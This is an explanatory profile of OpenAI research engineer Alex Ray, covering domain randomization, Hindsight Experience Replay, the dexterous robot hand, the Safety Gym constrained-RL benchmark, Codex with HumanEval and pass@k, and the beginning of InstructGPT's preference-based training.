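# Alex Ray: research engineering and alignment work at OpenAI

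## Who is Alex Ray, and what did Ray work on in OpenAI's robotics group?

Alex Ray is a research engineer who worked at OpenAI, first on robots and later on language models. Ray co-wrote papers on robot learning and on a benchmark for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. Ray also co-wrote the papers on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions. Ray posts as "A Ray" on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. In a collection of short posts there, titled *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*, Ray writes, "I work on AI alignment".

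Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes training language models "to act in accordance with the user's intention". Most of Ray's work at OpenAI also depends on reinforcement learning, which is training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes they want. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its actions. For a robot hand, the policy takes in the positions of the fingertips and the object and outputs a movement for each joint.

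### Career

OpenAI's *Team update*, a staff announcement that TechPulse files under 30 January 2017, listed Ray among the newest arrivals at the company, which then had 45 people. Ray had previously built radio encryption systems for small satellites at Planet Labs and, before that, worked on aerial robots at Airware. Ray has a degree in textile engineering from North Carolina State University (NCSU), where Ray helped design an inflatable habitat for Mars.

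The same biography appears almost word for word on MATS's *Alex Gray* page. MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established mentors. Both biographies mention the same two employers, unusual degree and Mars habitat, which is too much to match by chance. Alex Gray and Alex Ray are therefore the same person, and Ray did the mentoring under the name Gray.

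Ray's first OpenAI paper, from March 2017, was on training a vision system in simulation. The software library mujoco-py followed that June and Hindsight Experience Replay in July. Work on a robot hand that could turn blocks came out in August 2018. Ray's later papers are on other subjects and include Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe exploration, in 2019, the Codex paper in 2021 and the InstructGPT paper in 2022.

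On 27 April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z) listed Gray as a mentor for the second round of MATS, with Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. According to MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page, a profile of one of the fellows, that summer's cohort of 31 fellows and 7 mentors worked for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Gray's mentor page states that Gray "was a researcher at OpenAI" but gives no leaving date or later employer.

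### Domain randomization

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, noted that deep reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples. Collecting those on a physical robot could take thousands of hours, and random movements can be dangerous on real hardware. Simulation is faster and doesn't risk damaging a robot, but a network trained in a simulator tends to fail outside it because the simulated lighting, textures and friction never exactly match the real world. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap.

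Ray and five co-authors tried to close the gap by widely varying a crude simulator, which was easier than building a more faithful one. They reasoned that if the training images differed enough from one another, the network would handle the real world as one more variation.

They tested the idea on a narrow task. A network receives a single webcam picture of a table and has to output the position of a particular object on it. For every training picture, the simulator drew afresh:

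- the position and texture of every object, and the textures of the table, the floor, the background and the robot;
- the number, position and direction of the lights;
- the camera's place within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, its angle (by up to 0.1 radian, about six degrees) and its field of view;
- up to ten distractor objects, and some random noise over the whole image.

The images looked clearly artificial. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient between two random colours or a checker pattern. Since an object's colour changed from image to image, the network could learn to recognise it only by size and shape.

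The team then took 480 real webcam photographs of eight geometric objects from 70 to 105 cm away, without controlling the lighting or clearing the cables off the floor. The detectors located the objects to within 1.5 cm on average. Averaging the published errors over the eight shapes gives about 1.0 cm for an object alone, 1.2 cm with distractors on the table and 1.6 cm when something partly hid the object. The worst case was a partly hidden tetrahedron, with an error of 3.2 cm and a very wide spread.

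On simulated images the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the reality gap had narrowed but not closed. The team also made the task easier by fixing the height of the table in the simulator, which left two unknown coordinates instead of three. Still, the accuracy was comparable to that of traditional methods using a single camera at a similar distance, and it was good enough for a robot to grasp objects out of clutter. When the team removed parts of the training method one at a time, they found that the number of images, the number of textures, the distractors and the moving camera all mattered at least somewhat. Only the random noise made no difference. With enough textures, the network did not need earlier training on real photographs, which the team had expected to be essential.

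The idea of randomizing a simulator predated this paper. Tobin and colleagues named Sadeghi and Levine's work on indoor drone flight as the closest precedent. That work used about 200 prepared textures, most of them realistic, and the drone's task of avoiding walls required little precision. The 2017 paper added evidence that the method works for tasks requiring centimetre-level precision and that the textures need not be realistic.

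Randomization on this scale needs a simulator that can produce images very fast, and the group published its own tool for that. OpenAI's *Faster physics in Python*, which Ray wrote with Jonas Schneider, Peter Welinder, Jonathan Ho and Wojciech Zaremba, announced a major new version of mujoco-py on 28 June 2017. The library lets Python programs control MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use. The new version could draw images on a graphics processor about 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor, producing hundreds of synthetic images a second. It also had a component for running many simulations in parallel, which the team removed in 2018 because running separate processes gave most of the same benefit. OpenAI's *mujoco-py* page lists Ray as one of seven contributors. The library has since fallen out of use, and MuJoCo's *README* now marks it "unmaintained".

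### Hindsight Experience Replay

Simulation makes it easy for a robot to practise, but the robot learns nothing from practice if it never earns a reward. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to a marked spot and earns a reward only when the puck gets there. An untrained arm moves at random, so the puck almost never reaches the spot and nearly every attempt gets the same score. Designers can get round this by rewarding partial progress, but that takes careful work for each new task, and a badly chosen partial reward can teach the robot bad habits.

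*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), on which Ray was third of ten authors, proposed a way to learn from failures while keeping the simple yes-or-no reward. The policy receives the goal as part of its input, so a single network can practise for many goals. After a failed attempt, the algorithm replaces the intended goal in the recording with one that the attempt did reach, so the attempt counts as a success.

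For example, in a four-bit puzzle, the state is a row of four zeros and ones, and each action flips one of them. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the goal, and 0 when it does. The row starts at 0000 and the goal is 1110. An untrained policy makes four flips and ends at 0110.

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward if the goal is 1110 | Reward if the goal is 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
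| 1 | 0000 | fourth | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0001 | second | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0101 | fourth | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0100 | third | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step scores −1, so the training algorithm can't tell useful flips from wasted ones. With 0110 as the goal, the last step scores 0, and the policy can learn to flip the third bit when the row is 0100 and the goal is 0110. Intermediate states also work as goals. For example, the first two flips would have been a perfect solution if the goal had been 0101. After enough examples like these, a network can learn the general rule of flipping any bit that differs from the goal, and apply it to 1110.

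The relabelling is legitimate because changing the goal doesn't change what an action does, so flipping the third bit of 0100 gives 0110 whatever the goal was. The algorithm stores each step as a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$, the next state $s_{t+1}$, a goal $g$ and a reward $r(s_{t+1}, g)$. It then adds a copy with the same states and action, but replaces $g$ with some $g'$ reached later in the same attempt and recomputes the reward. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can use stored experience from attempts made under other goals or by earlier versions of the policy.

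Four bits make only 16 possible rows, so random flipping finds the goal fairly often, but the difficulty grows quickly with length. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), which applied the idea to another family of learning algorithms, used a bit-flipping test similar to the original. Methods without hindsight still found excellent policies with 8 bits (256 possible goals), but with 16 bits (65,536 goals) the hindsight version stood out for learning stably and from few samples.

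For the robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues used three simulated tasks (pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing) and gave a reward only for completion. When they removed the hindsight step, they found that it was crucial to training on these tasks. A policy trained in the simulator then completed the task on a physical robot. They call the method "a form of implicit curriculum". The description fits because clumsy early attempts supply easy goals, and better attempts later supply harder ones.

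If the arm never touches the puck, every relabelled goal is to leave the puck where it is, and the policy is rewarded without moving it. Relabelling therefore helps only after something else has brought the arm into contact with the puck.

Researchers still use hindsight experience replay. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) combined it with a simulator that varied the physics instead of the images. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) teaches it to process engineers, and *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies it to a different kind of learner.

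### The dexterous hand

The group's largest project during Ray's time there applied randomization to both physics and vision. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial tendon-driven robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people had found much use for it because it is so hard to control. The system received a target orientation for the block, then a new target once the block was close enough. The count of completed rotations stopped when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 rotations.

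All the training took place in a simulation that the team knew was inaccurate. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated soft contact surfaces as rigid. To compensate, the team randomized the physical properties for each episode. Friction ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the calibrated value and masses from 0.5 to 1.5 times, while the direction and strength of gravity changed slightly. The team also added delays, slack in the motors, random pushes on the block and moments when the tracking system lost a marker.

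The policy used a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The simulated physics changed with every episode, and this memory let the policy adjust to the block it was holding. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could predict from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy.

Progress on this task was easy to measure at every step, so training did not use hindsight relabelling. If $d_t$ is the angle between the block's current orientation and the target, the reward was $r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$, or how much the last movement reduced that angle. Reaching a target added 5 to the reward, and dropping the block subtracted 20. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization, which improves a policy in small steps using experience from its current version. A second network estimated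 future reward during training, and it could use simulated measurements, such as the block's velocity, that the real hand could not supply reliably.

A pool of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. With full randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of experience, or about 50 hours of real time. Without randomization, it reached the same simulated performance after about three years of experience, or an hour and a half, so nearly all the computing in the randomized version went toward making the policy robust to unknown physics.

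On the real hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran ten trials of each version:

| Version on the real hand | Median rotations in a row | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full set-up, block tracked by markers | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| Wrist joint locked | 28.5 | 9 and 50 |
| Block tracked by three cameras | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| Octagonal prism instead of block | 5 | 1 and 27 |
| No memory in the networks | 3 | 0 and 15 |
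| No randomized physics | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No randomization of any kind | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Ten trials that range from 1 to 50 give only a rough median, so the difference between 13 and 11.5 means little. The collapse without randomization means more, and wear on the hand cannot explain it, because the team alternated those trials with trials of the full version on the same robot over the same period. The full version still did much better in simulation, where it reached a median of 50. With a ball, the system failed after a few turns. The hand kept breaking, and repairs often changed its behaviour, so some of the other comparisons come from different days.

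Like the tabletop detector of 2017, the vision network trained only on synthetic pictures with random materials and lighting. On real images it misjudged the block's position by about 9 mm and its rotation by 5 degrees, but the control policy worked despite these errors. Without human demonstrations, the policy learned several grasps that people use. For precise grips, though, it tended to use the little finger, probably because that finger has an extra joint movement on this model of hand.

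### Ray's part in the robotics work

The author lists show little about what Ray contributed to the papers. Ray is third on both of the 2017 papers, which in machine learning usually indicates a substantial contribution but not what kind. The hand paper lists its sixteen authors alphabetically, so Ray's tenth place there doesn't indicate how much Ray contributed. For mujoco-py, there is a more direct record in Ecosyste.ms, which counts the changes each person has made to public software. It credits Ray with 32 changes, third after Schneider with 39 and Zaremba with 37. Such counts give a corrected typo the same weight as a new rendering system, but they do place Ray among the library's main builders.

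Schneider, Zaremba and Josh Tobin co-authored all three papers with Ray. Rachel Fong and Pieter Abbeel co-authored the two from 2017, and Marcin Andrychowicz, Bob McGrew and Peter Welinder co-authored Hindsight Experience Replay and the robot hand paper.

OpenAI had disbanded the robotics group by the summer of 2021. It opened a new robotics laboratory in February 2025, which had grown more than fourfold by 2026 (TMTPost, *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch*). The company is hiring for robotics again, with vacancies such as *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*.

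## How does the benchmark Ray built with Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei measure safe exploration?

OpenAI's robotics group confined trial and error to a simulator, where mistakes harmed nobody. Ray's next major paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), written with Achiam and Amodei, was about systems that have to learn in the real world. The three researchers expected that some settings, especially those involving people, would be too hard to simulate well and that developers would start training in them directly. With the paper they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing how safely different algorithms learn.

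The paper marks Ray and Joshua Achiam as equal contributors and lists Ray first, while OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), lists Achiam first. Neither specifies what each of them did. Achiam had already led the work on one of the algorithms they tested.

### Why trial and error is a safety problem

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do. OpenAI gave the example of a factory robot arm that starts its training by flailing at random and could hit someone working nearby. A barrier would protect people from an arm bolted to the floor, but it wouldn't work for a system that operates in many different places.

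Dario Amodei, the third author, had written about safe exploration three years earlier while at Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems. The paper gave the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can forbid a known danger outright, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a system running a power grid.

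In a 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues suggested building a suite of test environments with varied pitfalls that a careful learner could predict and avoid, including both physical and abstract catastrophes. Safety Gym does part of this. Its layouts vary endlessly, but all its dangers are physical objects or areas on a floor.

### Limits instead of penalties

The simplest way to discourage accidents is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. The trouble is that nobody knows beforehand which penalty will produce the behaviour they want. Suppose a delivery robot could learn any of three policies:

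| Policy | Reward | Collisions | Score with penalty 0.1 | Score with penalty 0.4 | Score with penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 20 | 50 | 15 | 0 | −30 |
| Drive carefully | 12 | 20 | 10 | 4 | −8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 the robot learns to drive fast, and with a penalty of 1 it learns to stand still. Careful driving scores highest only if the penalty is between about 0.27 and 0.6, and the designer would have to find that range by training the robot repeatedly. It is easier to set a limit of 25 collisions. That rules out fast driving, and careful driving earns more than standing still.

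Constrained reinforcement learning works this way. It keeps the reward for doing the task separate from the cost, a number that counts unsafe events. In Safety Gym the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the limit that the designer chooses. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many attempts.

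The framework was already twenty years old, and Ray and colleagues wanted the field to adopt it as a standard. They pointed out that safety engineers already think in terms of avoiding hazards, and that once a system is safe enough, making it safer has no further benefit. They also argued that a fixed penalty can produce a safe final policy without reducing accidents during training. Some researchers had instead defined safety as never doing anything irreversible. Ray and colleagues thought this was a reasonable rule of thumb for some robots but a poor general definition, because it also forbids good irreversible actions.

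### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can attempt three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals. The clutter in its way can include:

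- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter;
- vases, which are fragile blocks that it must not touch;
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles;
- gremlins, which are objects that move around;
- buttons other than the highlighted one.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and lets researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many more. That makes 27 environments, 18 of them with a safety limit. The software rearranges the layout for every attempt, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. The simulators in Ray's earlier robotics papers also varied, for a similar reason.

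At each step, the cost is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 if it isn't. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 in their experiments.

### The three measures

The first measure is return, the average total reward per attempt. The second is the average total cost per attempt, which has to end up at or below 25. The third is the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A robot that averaged exactly 25 per 1,000-step attempt throughout training would have a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025.

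Safety Gym uses the cost rate to measure safe exploration as well as the safety of the final behaviour. If two robots learn identical policies but one collides ten times as often during training, its cost rate will be ten times as high.

Ray and colleagues ranked any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that stays within it. Among policies within the limit, one beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. They admitted that the cost rate hides instability, since a training run that swings between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per attempt can have the same cost rate as one that stays at 25.

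### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the idea of a penalty but adjusts its size during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big]$$

where $J_r$ is the return, $J_c$ is the cost per attempt and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy with the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by the rule

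$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01. The new weight is 1 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 1.15. If the cost then falls to 20, the next update gives 1.15 + 0.01 × (20 − 25) = 1.10.

The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for Safe Policy Optimization, a later software library, shows how this weight, $\lambda$, affects what the robot learns. The code scores each action as $(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are how much more reward and cost the action brought than the policy's average. For example, a shortcut through a hazard that brings 1.1 more reward and 1 more cost than average scores +0.05 when $\lambda$ is 1, so training makes it more likely. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.15 lowers the score to about −0.02, and training then makes the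 shortcut less likely.

The weight tends to overshoot because it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost has come down, the penalty may be too high and the robot too cautious. The weight then falls, and the collisions return. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes a refinement that Achiam helped develop in 2020. It damps these swings by also taking into account the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing.

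### What the first experiments found

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which had been used to train the robot hand, and the older, related trust region policy optimization (TRPO) both ignored cost. Two others were Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The fifth was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others had published in 2017. CPO calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update to try to keep the policy within the limit throughout training.

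These are the averages over all 18 constrained environments, with ordinary PPO set to 1. Excess cost is how far the final policy went over the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simpler Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit, but CPO, Achiam's own algorithm, did not, although it earned much more reward. This contradicted the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the earlier tests.

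The comparison had weaknesses. Each algorithm had only three training runs per environment, the team tuned the settings by hand, and they left out a component of the original CPO that learned to predict failures. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared OpenAI's code with its own on four navigation tasks. On average, CPO's cost was 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.5 times with the new code, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.9 and 1.1 times. OpenAI's code therefore made CPO look worse than it needed to, but TRPO-Lagrangian was closer to the limit with both versions, and the two methods earned about the same reward with the new code.

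The Lagrangian methods were safer, but they also got much less reward than PPO. On the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian got 57% of PPO's reward. On Doggo it got 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian got none. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach Doggo to walk, but none of the constrained algorithms could teach it to do its tasks both well and safely.

### Who specifies the cost?

A robot trained this way avoids only what its cost function penalizes, so it has no reason to avoid a harm that the designers left out. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning therefore said that it moves the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function without solving it.

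Ray and colleagues responded to this criticism by arguing that constraints are compatible with learning from human feedback, the approach Ray later worked on with InstructGPT. If a system can learn a reward function from people's judgments, it can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both tasks.

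This is a good reason to keep the two separate, but the 2019 paper did not test it, and a learned cost function can still miss things. Others have since tried parts of the idea. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which constrained training made language models less toxic. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses four Safety-Gymnasium tasks to study how a robot can use people's keyboard demonstrations to learn to stay safe without being told the constraints.

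### How much harm does the limit allow?

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per attempt permits a lot of unsafe behaviour. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the target rate of 0.025 exactly would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Because the limit applies to an average, nine clean attempts followed by one with 250 unsafe steps would also satisfy it. Brushing against a vase counts the same as hitting a moving gremlin.

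Ray and colleagues answered in part that a designer can use the framework to set stricter rules, such as a lower limit, a restriction on the probability of a very unsafe attempt, or a separate limit for every situation the robot might be in. But under a stricter rule, the robot still doesn't know what is dangerous before it has tried it. Even with a limit of zero, the Lagrangian penalty grows only after something unsafe has happened. Ray and colleagues conceded that standard algorithms which don't store past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They recommended work on algorithms that reuse old experience or learn a model of the world and use it to predict danger.

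Another approach is to check each action before the robot takes it, much like the helicopter's override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such filters can sharply reduce or eliminate violations during training, while matching or beating the performance of constrained algorithms. Somebody still has to supply enough knowledge of the dangers for the filter to block the right actions.

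Some failures of safe exploration have little to do with algorithms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses accidents involving self-driving cars, one of which the US National Transportation Safety Board officially attributed to the company's "inadequate safety culture", in which staff had come to neglect existing safety procedures.

### The benchmark after 2019

Researchers adopted Safety Gym quickly. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) called it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. But it depended on the mujoco-py library, which lost support after 2021. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) reported that the existing code for constrained algorithms used an outdated version of TensorFlow and needed tens of millions of training steps. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, now lists its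 status as "Archive" and says no updates are expected.

Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built Safety-Gymnasium as a replacement. It runs directly on MuJoCo, keeps Point, Car and Doggo, and adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant", along with speed limits, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents at once. The team tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. Results were much less stable on the navigation tasks, which have random layouts. The team also adjusted Point and Car to stop them shaking, so scores from the old and new versions are not strictly comparable.

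Many researchers kept the limit of 25, but Spoor and colleagues found that this choice can strongly affect results. They did 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the standard Lagrangian method's return from 22.8 to 6.6 when Point had to reach goals at level 1, but made almost no difference when Point had to move in a circle without crossing a boundary. On the goal task with a limit of 25, the average cost of all three methods they compared exceeded the limit, though two exceeded it by only about half a point. They recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, and suggest 15 and 40 for the goal task.

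The original tasks are also still in use after seven years. *RECREG* (October 2026) tests a method that protects a learning robot with a recovery policy. In the level 1 goal task with Point, the method kept 78% of the return of an algorithm with no safety limit and cut the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%. The trade-off between reward and safety was steeper in the crowded level 2 layouts, where the method kept only 38% of the return and cut violations from 18.8% to 2.1%. A Lagrangian method got a higher return at both levels but had more violations.

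*CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, also measures safety throughout training but counts only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues preferred to count all cost, since a collision does the same harm whether or not the robot is within its limit. In the *CRAX* tests, the P3O algorithm learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks. It also exceeded the limit by the most during training on all but one task.

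## What was Ray's part in Codex and InstructGPT?

After Safety Gym, Ray worked on Codex and InstructGPT. Both are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text.

The best evidence of Ray's work on Codex is Ray's own account. In a LessWrong thread that began on 23 June 2022, about whether people should be able to keep their work out of AI training, Ray described working on the models that became Codex and wrote "I ran the first big code scrape" (an automated mass download from websites).

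*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) dates the collection of its training data to May 2020, but its description of the data doesn't name who collected it. Ray's scrape may have been that one or an earlier attempt. Ray is eleventh of the paper's 58 authors and not one of the six marked as equal contributors. Several of Ray's earlier collaborators are also authors, including Achiam and Amodei from Safety Gym and Welinder, McGrew and Zaremba from the robotics group.

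### Training a model on GitHub

The scrape covered 54 million public software repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and produced 179 GB of distinct files of Python code. The team removed files that were probably machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, which left 159 GB.

The team then fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on this code. Fine-tuning means training a model further on narrower material after it has learned from general text. As in the earlier training, the model sees the beginning of a file and predicts what comes next. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

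Chen and colleagues expected that training first on ordinary text would improve the final model, since users would describe programs in English. To their surprise it didn't, possibly because there was so much code to learn from, but it did make training faster. They also found that GPT-3's way of splitting text into tokens used far more of them than necessary on indentation in code. Adding special tokens for runs of blank space cut the number needed to represent code by about 30%.

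Larger models predicted code better, and the improvement was regular. The prediction error on unseen code followed

$$\left(\frac{N}{5.92\times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the input symbols. Under this formula, a model ten times larger has about 26% less error.

### Scoring programs by running them

Researchers had mostly graded code-writing models by comparing their output with a reference solution, often using BLEU, which measures text overlap. This works badly for code. If the task is to add 1 to every number in a list, a program that subtracts 1 looks almost identical to the right answer, while a correct program written in another style may look very different. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

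They therefore ran each program against unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for a given input. Programmers routinely judge their own code this way. The team ran the programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because code from an unknown source can damage the computer that runs it.

The team tested the model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description in English, and the model has to write the rest. The team wrote the problems by hand because solutions to many existing problems were already on GitHub. More than ten public repositories contained answers to problems from the competition site Codeforces. OpenAI then published HumanEval on GitHub, so models trained on code collected from there later could have seen its answers.

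The main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes all the tests. Making only $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so the team generated 200 programs per problem and calculated the chance from those. If $n$ is the number of programs and $c$ is the number that pass, the estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ programs that contain no correct program. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 2 pass. Of the 120 possible groups of 3, 56 contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

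The shortcut of calculating 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ from the success rate of 0.2 gives 0.49, but this method's estimates are too low on average. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time, its true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 0.75. If we generate two programs, the shortcut gives 0 when both fail, 0.75 when one passes and 1 when both pass. Weighted by how often each happens, these estimates average 0.625. The team's formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which average the correct 0.75.

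Chen and colleagues reported these percentages of HumanEval problems solved:

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | near 0 (smaller versions) |
| Tabnine, a commercial autocomplete tool | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8 | 70.2 |
| Codex-S | 37.7 | 77.5 |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J were free models whose training text was 8% GitHub code. Codex-S was a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions known to be correct.

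Repeated attempts helped so much because many problems were hard for Codex but not impossible. One published example was to write a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, which Codex got right about once in 200 tries. At that rate, 100 independent tries have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The team also made the model's output more random when it had many attempts, so that it wouldn't keep producing nearly the same wrong answer.

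The 100-attempt scores depend on having tests to pick out the right program, which a programmer using autocomplete usually doesn't have. The team therefore tried choosing the program the model had given the highest average log-probability per symbol. With this rule, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, more than with a single attempt but far below its 100-attempt score of 77.5%.

Codex still had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations and with tracking which operation applied to which variable. A separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. All these scores are now of historical interest because, as of late 2026, the best coding models work as agents and can often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

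### Should authors be able to opt out?

The programmers whose code was in those 54 million repositories had made it public, but not for use in training. In the June 2022 thread, Ray supported letting authors opt their code out. Ray also thought the discussion overlooked the legal work involved and the effort needed to set a standard.

The scrape is too large for any company to ask millions of owners one by one, so an opt-out needs a mark that scraping software can recognise and that companies agree to obey.

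In *Giving Newcomb's Problem to Infosec Nerds*, Ray suggested a norm of adding the BIG-bench canary string to any detailed description of an AI evaluation. BIG-bench is a large public collection of tests for language models, and its canary string is a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove test material from their training data. Ray hoped for a better "dont train on me" tag but called the canary string "the best we have" for now. The string protects a document only if the developer filters for it. Ray also suggested keeping such documents off the public internet or not linking to them from public posts.

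### How InstructGPT learned from people's preferences

Codex learned to predict what programmers on GitHub would write next, which isn't always what a user wants. Public code contains mistakes, and when the user's own code has a bug, the likely continuation may also be buggy. Ordinary language models have the same problem with text. Ouyang and colleagues called the usual training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely.

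InstructGPT was their attempt to fix this in GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a learned prediction of what people prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to make language models better at summarizing. InstructGPT applied it to almost any request a customer might make.

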